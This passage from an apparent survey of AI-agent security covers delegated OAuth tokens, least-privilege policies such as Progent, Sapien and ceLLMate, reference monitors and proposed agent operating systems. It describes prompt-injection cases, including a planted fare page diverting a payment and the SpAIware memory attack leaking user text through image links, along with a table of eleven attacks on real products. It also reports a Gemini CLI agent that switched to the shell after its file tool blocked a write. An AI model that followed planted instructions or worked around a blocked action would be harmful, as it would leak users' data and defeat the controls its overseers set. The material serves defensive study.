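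Even when token 3 is correct, the payment service can make only limited use of the list of agents in it. Under the token exchange standard, services must base their decision on the user and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information only. Even if the payment service knew that the travel agent had been hacked, refusing the request for that reason would violate the standard. The list is also the authorization server's record, which the agents themselves have not signed. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the path from one exchange to the next. The draft proposes six ways to do it, which differ partly in how much of the path each service can see.

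The token exchange standard allows a new token to carry less authority than the original but leaves that decision to the authorization server. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a stricter format, in which the token lists every delegation with its giver, receiver, time and scope. The service that finally receives the token checks that the receiver in each delegation is the giver in the next, and that no giver passed on scope it did not have.

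That rule would catch a booking agent that tried to read the employee's email, but it works poorly with the way services name their scopes. The employee might approve only `trips:book`, assuming that booking includes paying. A program that compares labels would treat `payments:charge` as a new permission, and the check would fail. Either she has to approve payments explicitly at the start, as in token 1 above, or somebody has to write down which permissions imply which others for every service an agent might use.

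South discusses a different kind of token, called a macaroon, and a similar format called Biscuits. With a macaroon, the travel agent can add a restriction that reduces the token's authority without contacting the authorization server, and the booking agent can't remove it. This suits agents that create helpers every few seconds. But the authorization server may have no record of which tokens exist, which makes them harder to cancel. Token exchange has a milder form of this problem, since cancelling token 1 doesn't automatically cancel tokens 2 and 3.

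The easy case assumed one authorization server. More realistically, the booking agent and the payment service belong to other companies with their own servers. Kasselman and colleagues describe a method for passing authority between companies. The travel agent asks the employer's authorization server for a signed grant, then exchanges it for an access token at the booking company's authorization server. This works if the booking company has already agreed to trust the employer's server and can match the employee to an account. At the next step, the payment company has to trust the booking company's report of what the employer said the employee approved.

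Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one hop well but lacks what longer chains need. The gap is partly a lack of agreement, because the drafts show that engineers know how to sign a chain and check it. As with routes on the Internet, a signed path is of little use until every company along it takes part. The employee has the most to gain from this but controls none of those companies.

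### The confused deputy

If all of those companies did take part, the payment service could verify every step back to the employee. It could still pay a thief because of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority is tricked into using it for someone else. Norm Hardy, who named the problem in 1988, described a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in a system folder, which also held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because it checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler did.

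Some confused deputies come from careless handling of tokens. Suppose an MCP server connects many agents to a file-storage company and uses the same client ID for all of them, so they look like one client to the company. If the employee has already approved that client, the company might not ask her again, and an attacker who registers his own agent with the server could use her earlier approval to access her files. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires such a server to get her consent for each newly registered client. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, says that the July revision turned lessons from such failures into firm requirements.

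Those requirements don't help when the deputy is confused by something it reads. Suppose the booking agent opens a fare page that an attacker has edited. The page says that airlines now require a €380 "seat guarantee", payable to a certain account before booking. The booking agent acts on this and requests a token to pay €380 to that account. The authorization server receives a genuine token 2, a known agent's identity and an amount below €420, so it issues the token. The payment service finds that the signatures are valid, the scope covers payments and the chain leads back to the employee.

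The delegation chain is also accurate. The employee did authorise the travel agent, and the travel agent did pass the task to the booking agent. But the account number came from a web page, so the attacker needed no authority of his own. The chain has no field for the number's source because it records only who gave authority to whom.

More detail in the token helps only if someone set that detail before the agent read the hostile text. The €420 limit was already in token 2, so it caps the loss. The booking agent chose the payee in token 3, so that token names the attacker's account. If token 2 had allowed payment only to the airline, the authorization server would have refused the request, unless the travel agent had taken the payee from the same page. A Cart Mandate would give the employee a chance to notice the odd charge if she signed it herself, but not if the agent produced it under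 her earlier instruction to spend up to €900 on a trip to Lisbon.

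## Giving an agent only the permissions its task needs

Least privilege requires someone to set an agent's limits in advance for every task. For example, someone has to restrict a booking agent to paying only the airline before it opens a hostile page.

On a phone, the app developer lists in advance the permissions an app needs. She can do this because the app has one purpose, and anyone can check her list against the code. In 2011, researchers at Berkeley wrote a program called Stowaway that checked 940 Android apps this way and found that about a third requested permissions they never used.

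Stowaway could not work out which permissions a task needs by examining an agent's harness, because the harness contains every tool the agent might use and the user describes the task only later, in a sentence. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe *Sapien*, a policy system from Google, and give the example of a tool that sends money. The agent needs the tool when the user asks it to refund whoever paid her last week. If she asks for a summary of her inbox, any payment would be unauthorized. A fixed policy has to allow the tool for both requests or block it for both.

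### One comment on GitLab

Christodorescu and colleagues work through a very small errand. A developer tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a website where programmers store code and discuss bugs and tasks, which it calls issues. The narrowest policy for this request has three parts:

1. The agent may open issue 745.
2. It may write in the comment box there.
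3. It may not use anything else in GitLab or in the developer's browser session.

This policy depends on the issue number, so nobody could have written it before the developer typed her request. The permissions she can easily hand over are much broader. To post a comment with one of GitLab's traditional personal access tokens, a program needs the `api` scope, which lets it read and write in every project where she can. A browser agent may not need a token, because it works inside her logged-in browser.

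| What the agent could do | Narrow policy | Token with `api` scope | Logged-in browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on issue 745 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comment on other issues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read private code in her other projects | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delete a project she owns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use other sites where she is logged in | No | No | Yes |

The extra access matters because other people can write on the issue page. If a stranger has left instructions there, an agent with the `api` scope might follow them and copy private code into a public comment, whereas an agent under the narrow policy couldn't open the code.

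The developer then asks the same agent to summarise issue 745, which requires reading but no writing. One option is to clear the agent's context and work out a new policy from the new request. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure because it removes the stranger's text, but the agent also forgets whatever the developer has told it about the issue.

The other option is to keep the context and add the new permissions to the old ones. The agent can then still use the comment box while it reads a page of other people's text, although it doesn't need one to write a summary. After ten requests, it has the permissions for ten tasks. The Model Context Protocol's rule for widening a token's permissions has the same effect.

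Keeping the context and replacing the permissions would be better, but something has to choose the new ones. If a model chooses them after reading the whole conversation, the stranger's text can influence the choice. A model that reads only what the developer wrote avoids this, but it can choose permissions for "summarise issue 745" and not for "now summarise the one it depends on", because the second issue's number appears only on issue 745's page.

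### Roles and temporary permissions

The simplest way to limit an agent is to give it a role, a named set of permissions that an administrator defines for everyone who does the same job. An "issue commenter" role might let an agent read and comment on all the issues in one project. Roles are easy to audit and don't require a model to interpret anything. They work well for an agent that only sorts support tickets. But a general assistant's role would have to cover every task its user might assign, so it would end up close to the user's own permissions.

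A company can also grant permissions for one task and withdraw them afterwards. The developer's agent might have access to the comment box for only five minutes, so an attacker who took control of the agent an hour later could not use it. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that withdrawing access to a source only prevents further reading, and the agent keeps what it has already read. Withdrawing a credential also doesn't cancel a request that another service has already received, so an order might still go through after the agent has lost permission to buy.

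*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that would bring back the phone's practice of declaring permissions in advance, but for each task instead of each app. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest listing the files, network addresses, tools and outputs it needs. The system then builds an environment that contains only those. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the environment has no function for reaching it. This prevents an agent from quietly acquiring new abilities, but somebody still has to know what belongs in the manifest.

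Governments have started to ask for temporary permissions. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the six agencies recommend that organisations:

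- limit an agent's access to the exact resources, operations and period its task requires;
- replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete;
- adjust permissions for each sub-task, and withdraw any extra ones as soon as it is finished;
- issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use, and demand fresh cryptographic proof of the agent's identity before every privileged call;
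- check authorization at every request through a central decision point;
- prevent agents from changing their own permissions.

To show why repeated checks are needed, the agencies describe a customer-support agent whose company gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the company added without a proper review. The agent still relies on the old "allow" decisions, so the attacker can reach account functions that should have required a new check each time.

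Most of this is standard practice for other software, and companies can do much of it with products they own. The agencies don't seem to think it is enough, because they also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. They ask for each agent to have the minimum access its task requires, but they don't explain how to work out that minimum from a sentence describing the task.

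### Putting the limit in the token

Ordinary OAuth scopes are short labels, so GitLab would need a separate label for every issue to express the narrow policy. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, lets a program send a structured description instead. Each description has a type, which determines how to read the rest, and can specify locations, actions, kinds of data and a particular item. If GitLab supported a type for issues, the agent's request might include this:

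```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "gitlab_issue",
  "locations": ["https://gitlab.com"],
  "identifier": "acme/website/issues/745",
  "actions": ["read", "comment"]
}]
```

The authorization server can show the developer these details before she approves them, and it passes the approved version to GitLab with the token. GitLab then checks the issue number and the action as well as the token's validity. A similar description for payments could set the amount and payee.

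The existing permission mechanism can be adapted just by adding fields. However, each service has to define its own permission types, and an authorization server must refuse any type it doesn't recognise. If GitLab offered only a type that covers whole projects, the agent could not ask for anything narrower.

A credential can also permit more than the policy behind it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that permits sending mail in general, so the mail server accepts a message to Bob even though it checks the credential correctly. The system is safe only if the policy allows every effect that the credentials and checks allow in practice. The set of effects allowed in practice can also grow without any change to the policy, for example if an update to a tool makes it forward data to an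 outside company.

Kasselman and colleagues tell agents to request only the minimum scopes and authorization details for a task. They call the task a "mission" and expect a planning step to turn it into a list of permissions before the agent requests any, but they explicitly leave out how that step works. Their draft therefore covers how to request and carry permission to comment on issue 745, but not how to derive that permission from what the developer typed.

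### Policies written by a model

Several research groups have used a language model for this missing step and ordinary code to enforce the result. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses policies made of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "allow Slack messages if the recipient is Alice", and blocks any tool call that no rule allows.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A model reads the request and writes a first policy that allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. One of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. Even if the agent tries to obey, the call fails because the policy has no rule that allows sending email.

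The attacker's message might also fool the model that updates the policy. Progent therefore passes every proposed change to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If none exists, the change only narrows the policy and takes effect automatically. Otherwise, a person or a preset rule must approve it.

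On GitLab, replacing "read and comment on issue 745" with "read issue 745" would narrow the agent's permissions, so the developer's follow-up request would need no approval. Adding access to the issue that 745 depends on would widen them and so would need approval. Christodorescu and colleagues had called for policy languages that allow this kind of reasoning about how each new policy changes an agent's overall privileges.

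Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. Progent cut the attacks' success rate from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent there, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second benchmark, ASB. The researchers report that the agents remained about as useful, and that only 6 percent of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

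For these tests, the researchers set Progent to approve every expansion, as a careless user might. The solver therefore could not have stopped any attack, and the low attack success rates depended on how well the model wrote and updated the policies. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, written before the agent had read anything hostile, reduced the rate to 2.5 percent.

Tiffany and colleagues' system, Sapien, can also specify the order of tool calls and refer to the results of earlier ones. For the refund, a policy can require the agent to list last week's transactions first, and then let it send money only to someone on the list and only in the amount received. In Sapien's notation, where a dot means "then", the GitLab request might become:

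```
open_issue(id=745) . post_comment(id=745, body="We're done")
```

The model that writes this policy sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation. If the request refers to outside text, such as an online to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent fetches the list. Anyone who can edit the list can influence the policy. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user has asked the agent to do whatever is on the list.

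Sapien's security test is stricter than Progent's because it assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. An attack counts as blocked only if the policy permits no sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien was compared with a simpler policy, also written by a model, that lists the tools the agent may use for the task. Toolathlon, the second benchmark, has longer tasks and more than 600 tools.

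| Policy | AgentDojo attacks blocked | AgentDojo tasks lost, of 97 | Toolathlon attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 82.7–86.8% | 0–2 | 32.4% |
| Sapien | 93.2–95.2% | 1–5 | 64.6% |

The ranges cover four models, while the Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash alone. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks, agents under Sapien completed 43 of 80 runs across the four models, compared with 45 with no policy. Real attacks would succeed less often than those in the table, because an attacker would first have to take control of the agent.

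When Sapien made a task fail, it was often because the model had guessed wrongly about data it had not seen. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Another blocked a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank had recorded it as a single payment. Other policies left out a tool the agent needed for reading.

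Simpler policies can also be too strict. A model that has to allow or forbid email for a whole task may forbid it to be safe, while Sapien can allow one message to one address. This is one reason agents using Sapien completed more Toolathlon tasks than agents limited by a tool list.

Some projects start from an organisation's standing rules instead of a user's request. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates written instructions into Cedar, a formal language for access policies. On a benchmark of medical tasks, its policies covered substantially more of the written rules than earlier hand-coded ones. *RAISE* (2026) trains models to write Cedar policies, using the results of formal checks. Standing rules change less often than requests, so a person can realistically review the translation before anyone relies on it.

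### What the formal check leaves open

Code enforces these policies the same way every time, but a model generates them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this makes the trusted computing base probabilistic again, since nothing guarantees that a generated policy grants only the permissions the task needs.

Progent's solver doesn't remove this uncertainty. It can prove that one policy allows no more than another because both are written in a formal language, but it can't check the first policy against the developer's sentence, which isn't written in one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a correct policy should agree with the user's words on every authorization decision the agent could face, but acknowledges that any automatic test for this would be probabilistic. Somebody also has to define words such as "sensitive" for each workplace before a program can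 check them.

Moving the model's judgement to the start of the task still makes the model much harder to attack. A model that sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation reads nothing the attacker wrote, whereas a guard model that inspects tool calls can. It may still misread the request, but attackers can't increase the error rate by trying again. This advantage depends on trustworthy tool documentation and disappears when the model has to read outside material to extend the policy. Vague requests are also a problem because they lead to broad policies, as Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge.

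The minimum set of permissions also depends on how the agent decides to do the task. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent can prepare a report on the company's own computers or by sending a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. If the agent picks the outside service, a program that works out the minimum permissions for that plan will include permission to send the records out, although the task doesn't require it. Among plans that would produce a good enough report, they suggest preferring one that needs no permissions beyond those the user has already granted.

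Training can encourage models to choose such plans. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained model safely completed all 1,020 test runs on kinds of task it had not seen in training. The untrained model, given the same instruction to use as few privileges as possible, safely completed 689. The researchers had chosen the trained model as the most stable of three versions. On a routine set of tasks, it succeeded safely 97.6 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for the other two. This training changes what an agent tends to request, so the agent still needs an enforced limit for when it requests more than the task needs.

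### Harm within the permissions

Critics can object that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Even the three-part GitLab policy lets the agent write anything in the comment box. The agent could announce that the team has abandoned the work, or reveal something confidential the developer said earlier in the conversation.

The Toolathlon results partly support the objection. Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks that used the same tools and data as the user's task. In one, the agent had to compile feedback from job interviews, and the attacker wanted it to change a rejection into "strong hire". The agent needed permission to write that file, so a list of allowed tools couldn't prevent the change. Such lists stopped about a third of the Toolathlon attacks, while Sapien's finer permissions, which set conditions on the arguments and order of tool calls, stopped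 about two thirds.

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an incident caused largely by carelessly granted permissions. A company gives an agent write access to the whole file system so that it can install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. Its permissions allow this, but it doesn't need access to the logs to install patches. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs.

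Permissions can also fail to prevent harm that comes from a combination of permitted steps. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which passes the job to two helpers and lets each buy one. Both helpers stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, the helpers can share a record of the remaining allowance and reserve a purchase in it before buying. They have to check the record and make the reservation in a single step, or both could claim the same allowance. Databases have long used this technique, but if an agent retries a failed purchase in a different way, the system may not recognise it as the same purchase.

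The objection is hardest to answer when the permitted action requires judgement. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop a seller from tricking a shopping agent into preferring their product to other valid choices. Buying a product is the task, so there is no unnecessary permission to remove. Sapien's policy for the GitLab comment avoids the problem by fixing the exact words, but nobody can fix the words of a summary before the agent has read the issue. Sapien can use a second model to check whether a summary is faithful, but that model reads the same hostile text as the agent, so the security test assumed that the check would always pass.

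Narrow permissions limit harm more for some tasks than for others. Under the narrow GitLab policy, the worst outcome is a bad comment on one issue, which the developer can delete, though others may already have read it. An agent that shortlists job applicants can do serious harm even if its only permission is to write the shortlist.

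## Enforcing limits outside the model

A permission limits an agent only if the agent can't disable or bypass the mechanism that enforces it. On a laptop, the kernel enforces file permissions whether the program requesting access is buggy, hostile or confused. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should do the same for agents by treating the model as an untrusted component and checking its requests at the action boundary. This boundary is the set of interfaces through which an agent reads files, runs commands, uses the network or saves anything it will load later.

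Under this position, the reason for a bad request doesn't matter. A model might try to send a contract to a stranger because of a hostile email, because it misread the user, or because training gave it aims its makers didn't intend. The check blocks the request in every case, and a blocked request doesn't count as a security failure. Training still helps, since a model that seldom makes forbidden requests leaves less for the check to catch, but the security argument has to hold for any model.

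Code that checks tool calls from outside the model has to withstand whatever the model sends, just as a kernel has to withstand any request from a hostile process, including malformed ones. In this arrangement, the trusted computing base consists of the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. Tools and their results are mostly outside it.

### One tool call from proposal to result

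Suppose the employee's mail agent has written its summary of the product launch and is about to save it. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, describe a standard sequence of checks for tool calls. For this call, it might work like this:

1. The model returns text that names the file-writing tool, a path and the summary. This is only a proposal, and nothing has happened yet.
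2. Ordinary code compares the proposal with the arguments the tool accepts. It also writes the path out in full, so that `notes/../payroll.txt` can't pass for a file in the notes folder.
3. The reference monitor looks up whether this agent may write to that folder, and refuses if the rules give no clear answer.
4. Other checks cover risk and budget, such as whether the text contains data that must stay inside the company, and how many calls the agent has already made.
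5. The tool runs in a sandbox that contains the notes folder and has no network connection.
6. Code checks the tool's output before the harness adds it to the model's context.
7. The system adds the request, the decision and the reason to a log that nobody can edit.

The third and fifth steps overlap deliberately. If a bug in the monitor lets it approve a write to the payroll file, the tool can't find that file from inside the sandbox. The monitor can be split across several programs. A company might check files in one place and network traffic in another, as long as the checks together cover every route.

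### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on commercial and experimental agents to identify which of five security principles each one violated. Least privilege and complete mediation are the familiar ones. Tamper resistance means that an attacker can't change the trusted computing base. Secure information flow means that sensitive data doesn't reach places it shouldn't. The last, "human weak link", requires a design to account for people who misread a prompt or choose a bad setting.

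All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, so the table lists only the other principles.

| Attack | What happened | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A hidden instruction in a message made Copilot find private data and hide it in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | A web page made the coding agent publish its file system online | Least privilege |
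| Devin, secret leaks | Planted instructions made it send out secret keys | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory ("SpAIware") | A document planted lasting instructions in the app's memory | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | The coding agent edited its own settings file, which let an attacker run commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation |
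| Terminal DiLLMa | Model output contained control codes that the terminal program obeyed | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub issue led the browser agent to copy private details onto an attacker's page | Human weak link |
| Cursor ("AgentFlayer") | A work ticket made the code editor leak secrets from the developer's machine | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Hidden instructions sent keys out through the ping command | Least privilege |
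| AI ClickFix | A web page persuaded an agent to paste a command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

The 2024 ChatGPT memory attack lasted longest once it had worked. The ChatGPT app for Mac had a Memories feature, which stored facts about the user and supplied them to later conversations. The attacker put instructions in a document or on a website, and when the user had ChatGPT read it, the app saved those instructions as a memory. From then on, every new conversation began with the attacker's text in the context, even if the user had closed the original document. The instructions were to display an invisible image from the attacker's server and to include what the user had written in the image's address. When the app requested that address to load the image, it sent the user's words to the attacker.

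A check at the action boundary could have stopped this attack by refusing either to save a memory that came from outside material or to load images from unknown servers. Neither rule works for everyone. A user may want ChatGPT to remember a hotel's address from a web page, for example, and the first rule would block that. The right rule depends on what the user asked for, so enforcement can only be as good as the policy someone derives from her request.

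The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who specialises in making agents leak data, which may be why information flow appears in every row. The classification also depends partly on judgement. The table omits excessive privilege as a cause of the memory attack and two principles for Cursor, though the paper's discussion includes them. The analysis is also retrospective, since nobody rebuilt these products with the missing protections and reran the attacks.

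### Two ways to write the same file

Complete mediation is the easiest principle for agent developers to violate without noticing, because agents usually have several tools that can do the same thing. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ring-0 by Default* on three coding agents that run on a developer's machine: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

The researchers first replaced the model with a script that issued tool calls directly. If a forbidden call went through, the harness had no working check against it, even if a well-behaved model would never have made the call. They then had the same real model do the task in all three products, and repeated each test five times.

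Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in "bypass" mode, the most permissive setting. But the agent also had a shell, a tool that runs typed commands, and a shell command could write there. In all five runs with the real model, the file ended up outside the folder. In four of them, the model tried the file tool first and switched to the shell when the write was blocked. The model was finishing its task, with no attacker involved.

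Network access had the same gap. The built-in tools for fetching web pages in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which machine they were contacting, but a shell command in any of the three products could reach a machine on the internal network. In bypass mode, all three agents could also overwrite their own settings files. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the products then applied the new settings, but the attack on Amp worked because Amp did apply them.

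A check in the kernel limits both the file tool and the shell, since both need the kernel to write a file. Codex CLI uses a sandbox with this kind of check in its default mode. Claude Code's default mode relies on asking the user for permission.

However, a sandbox around the whole agent doesn't protect its parts from each other. When one agent starts another to help with a task, the helper may need fewer rights than its parent. In all 45 runs that tested the helper's write access, it could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

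These tests were part of a larger comparison, in which Li and colleagues looked for 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks in current agents. Only 11 worked essentially as they do in an operating system, and 65 were missing. Most of the missing ones are protections, such as limits on memory use or a boundary between privileged and ordinary code. The count is rough at best, because 84 of the verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design, and because it treats a missing debugger the same as a missing privilege boundary, which is much more serious. Only two of the 25 verdicts they tested changed, though.

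The same paper applies Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor to common defences. Rules written into the prompt fail all three, because the model may not follow them, injected text can override them, and nobody can verify their effect. A sandbox on the host machine passes all three, but only because the paper takes "verifiable" to mean that someone can check the policy in advance. Anderson's panel wanted a monitor small enough to test completely, and the kernels behind today's sandboxes are far larger than the one the panel rejected in 1972.

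### Clicks say too little, and tasks say too much

A boundary has to be at a level where requests have a clear meaning. File access is a good level for protecting files because "write to the payroll folder" means the same thing whichever program does it. An agent that operates a screen offers no comparable level, because it acts through clicks and keystrokes. A rule that allows a click at position (246, 1023) is useless, since the button there may be "reply" on one page and "delete" on the next.

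Blocking individual actions fails too, because there are many ways to reach the same page. In one experiment, researchers blocked a browser agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, but the agent searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result.

A user's instruction like "Don't share anything sensitive" expresses what she wants, but a reference monitor can't evaluate it. Security researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the distance between the level at which people express a policy and the level at which a machine can enforce it.

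Ordinary computers reduce the gap with layers, each enforcing rules based on the information available to it. The kernel tracks which program is writing to which folder but doesn't distinguish cookies from other data. The browser, one layer up, tracks which cookies belong to which website. An agent goes from a sentence to a click with no layer in between to enforce rules, so engineers have to find or build one.

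### ceLLMate and the web request

Limits on browser agents can be enforced at a layer that already exists, the requests a browser sends to a website's server. The browser has to send a request before anything changes on the server, and that request has a fairly stable meaning. On GitLab, for example, the same request adds a login key to the user's account whichever button or keyboard shortcut triggered it. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that checks these requests and ignores the clicks.

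Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for at most $50. ceLLMate would handle the task like this:

1. Before any of this, Amazon publishes an "agent sitemap", a file that lists the site's security-relevant requests and gives each a name, such as `ViewCart` or `PlaceOrder`. For `PlaceOrder`, the file also specifies where on the checkout page to find the total.
2. Amazon, or a third party that users trust, writes small policies in terms of those names. One of them allows `PlaceOrder` if the total is no more than a maximum amount.
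3. A language model reads the user's request, works out which websites it involves, and selects the fewest policies that would let the agent do the job. It sets the maximum to 50. Like the model that writes Sapien's policies, it reads nothing from the web at this stage.
4. The user confirms the selection.
5. The extension intercepts every request from the agent's browser session and looks it up. It allows the request, blocks it, or runs a short function, which for `PlaceOrder` compares the total with 50.

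If a hostile product review contains instructions for the agent to open the user's Gmail and delete a message, the extension blocks the request because no selected policy covers Gmail.

Even this simple rule took some work to enforce. Amazon's total appears on the checkout page but not in the order request, and the browser discards the page before sending the request, so the extension has to store the total. If the agent changes the quantity and orders immediately, the stored total may be out of date. Meng and colleagues therefore put a small program between the agent and the browser to slow down rapid changes. A $50 limit also permits two orders of $49 each, so the extension can count orders.

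The researchers tested enforcement with two GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. They took twelve attacker goals from an existing benchmark, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's login key. The benchmark's injected texts seldom fooled recent models, so the researchers assumed that the attacker had full control of the agent and wrote a script to carry out each goal. ceLLMate blocked all twelve. Every goal required a request that the policy forbade, so the experiment was a good test of whether the check works, but it did not cover attacks that stay within the policy, such as posting a harmful comment.

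Selecting policies was less reliable than enforcing them. On 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks, three leading models chose the right policies at least 94 percent of the time in each category. For shopping tasks that also needed a value, such as a maximum price, the models got both the policies and the values right in 81 to 97 percent of cases. One model, asked to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, selected a policy for shopping carts because that policy mentioned a price limit. A user who notices such a mistake can correct it at the confirmation step. The extension increased the load time for a series of GitLab pages by 7 to 15 percent, a much shorter delay than an agent's wait for its model.

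ceLLMate's main weakness is the sitemap. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and somebody would have to do this for every site and update it whenever the site changed. If a sitemap omits an action, the user is no better protected there than before, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. The extension also doesn't check WebSockets, connections that stay open and carry messages in each site's own format, which many sites use for live updates.

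Sitemaps could still be easier to adopt than some of the Internet repairs that stalled. A site that publishes a sitemap helps its own users as soon as their browsers can read it, even if no other site has published one. Volunteers or companies could also write sitemaps for sites that don't provide their own, much as volunteers maintain the lists that ad blockers use.

### Proposals for an agent operating system

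In 2026, several groups published designs for the missing layer that would cover all of an agent's actions, under confusingly similar names. The groups disagree about how much of the existing operating system to keep and whether a language model or another classifier should help decide what to allow.

Sharma and Shah's design keeps the most of the existing operating system. Their Agent Operating System is a set of ordinary services on top of Linux or Windows, which still isolates programs and allocates the machine's resources. The services track each agent's identity, goals and permissions, and run the sequence of checks described above. The trusted computing base excludes both models and classifiers, although the design consults classifiers on questions such as whether a document is confidential.

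Steinder and Franke, at IBM, propose a third layer above Linux and Kubernetes, the system that many companies use to run programs across clusters of servers. They list thirteen building blocks and compare each with its older equivalent. The older equivalent of a tool call is the system call, which has a precise definition. An agent's tool call depends on how the model interprets language, so it might delete records in bulk because somebody wrote "clean up old records". Their layer would label each tool call as reversible, possible to compensate for, or irreversible, and require extra authority for the irreversible ones. They judge none of the thirteen building blocks to be complete.

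Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, propose the most extensive changes. Their AgenticOS has a very small kernel that only isolates agents, schedules them and records what software they started with. Agents can't open files or network connections directly. Instead, they make structured calls such as `FetchJSON` or `SendMessage`. One component checks each call against the manifest, and another carries it out. The second component also holds the passwords and keys, so a compromised agent has none to steal. The design depends on keeping these calls narrow. If agents could combine them to do anything an ordinary program can, they would again have the general interface that AgenticOS was meant to replace.

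In *AgentOS*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) replace the desktop with a single interface where the user types or speaks, and hide an existing kernel underneath. A "Semantic Firewall" checks incoming text for malicious intent and outgoing actions for leaks.

| Proposal | What it keeps | What it adds | What decides whether to allow a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Shah | Linux or Windows | Services that manage agents and check their calls | Fixed rules, which may use a classifier's labels |
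| Steinder and Franke | Linux and Kubernetes | A third layer with thirteen building blocks | Rules for permissions; for behaviour, classifiers and people |
| Zhao and colleagues | Hardware isolation | A tiny kernel and a narrow set of calls | A comparison with the manifest |
| Liu and colleagues | An existing kernel, out of sight | A natural-language interface and agent manager | A judgement about intent, backed by sandboxes |

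Liu and colleagues' design relies most openly on a classifier, so an attacker can again influence the guard by choosing its input. They partly compensate with sandboxes and with labels that stop untrusted data from triggering sensitive operations. Steinder and Franke dislike classifiers in this role but see no replacement yet. Older systems such as SELinux, which enforces fixed rules inside Linux, definitively allow or deny every request, but no formal language yet makes this possible for rules about prompts and messages.

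Sharma and Shah's compromise is less strict than it sounds because its fixed rules can depend on a classifier's labels. If the rules forbid confidential documents from leaving the company, but the classifier labels a confidential contract as public, the system will apply the rules correctly and still send the contract out. A classifier does less damage if it can only refuse requests that the fixed rules would otherwise allow. Its mistakes may then block useful work or miss an attack, but they can't give the agent any permission that the rules don't.

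The commercial agents Claude Code and Codex CLI already have modes in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. When Li and colleagues fed both reviewers' software empty replies, errors and dropped connections, it blocked the action every time, as a fail-safe default requires. However, both reviewers read text that the agent has written, and Codex CLI's also reads the agent's justification for what it is about to do. Li and colleagues didn't try to trick either reviewer into approving a harmful action.

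### Four agents and sixteen attacks

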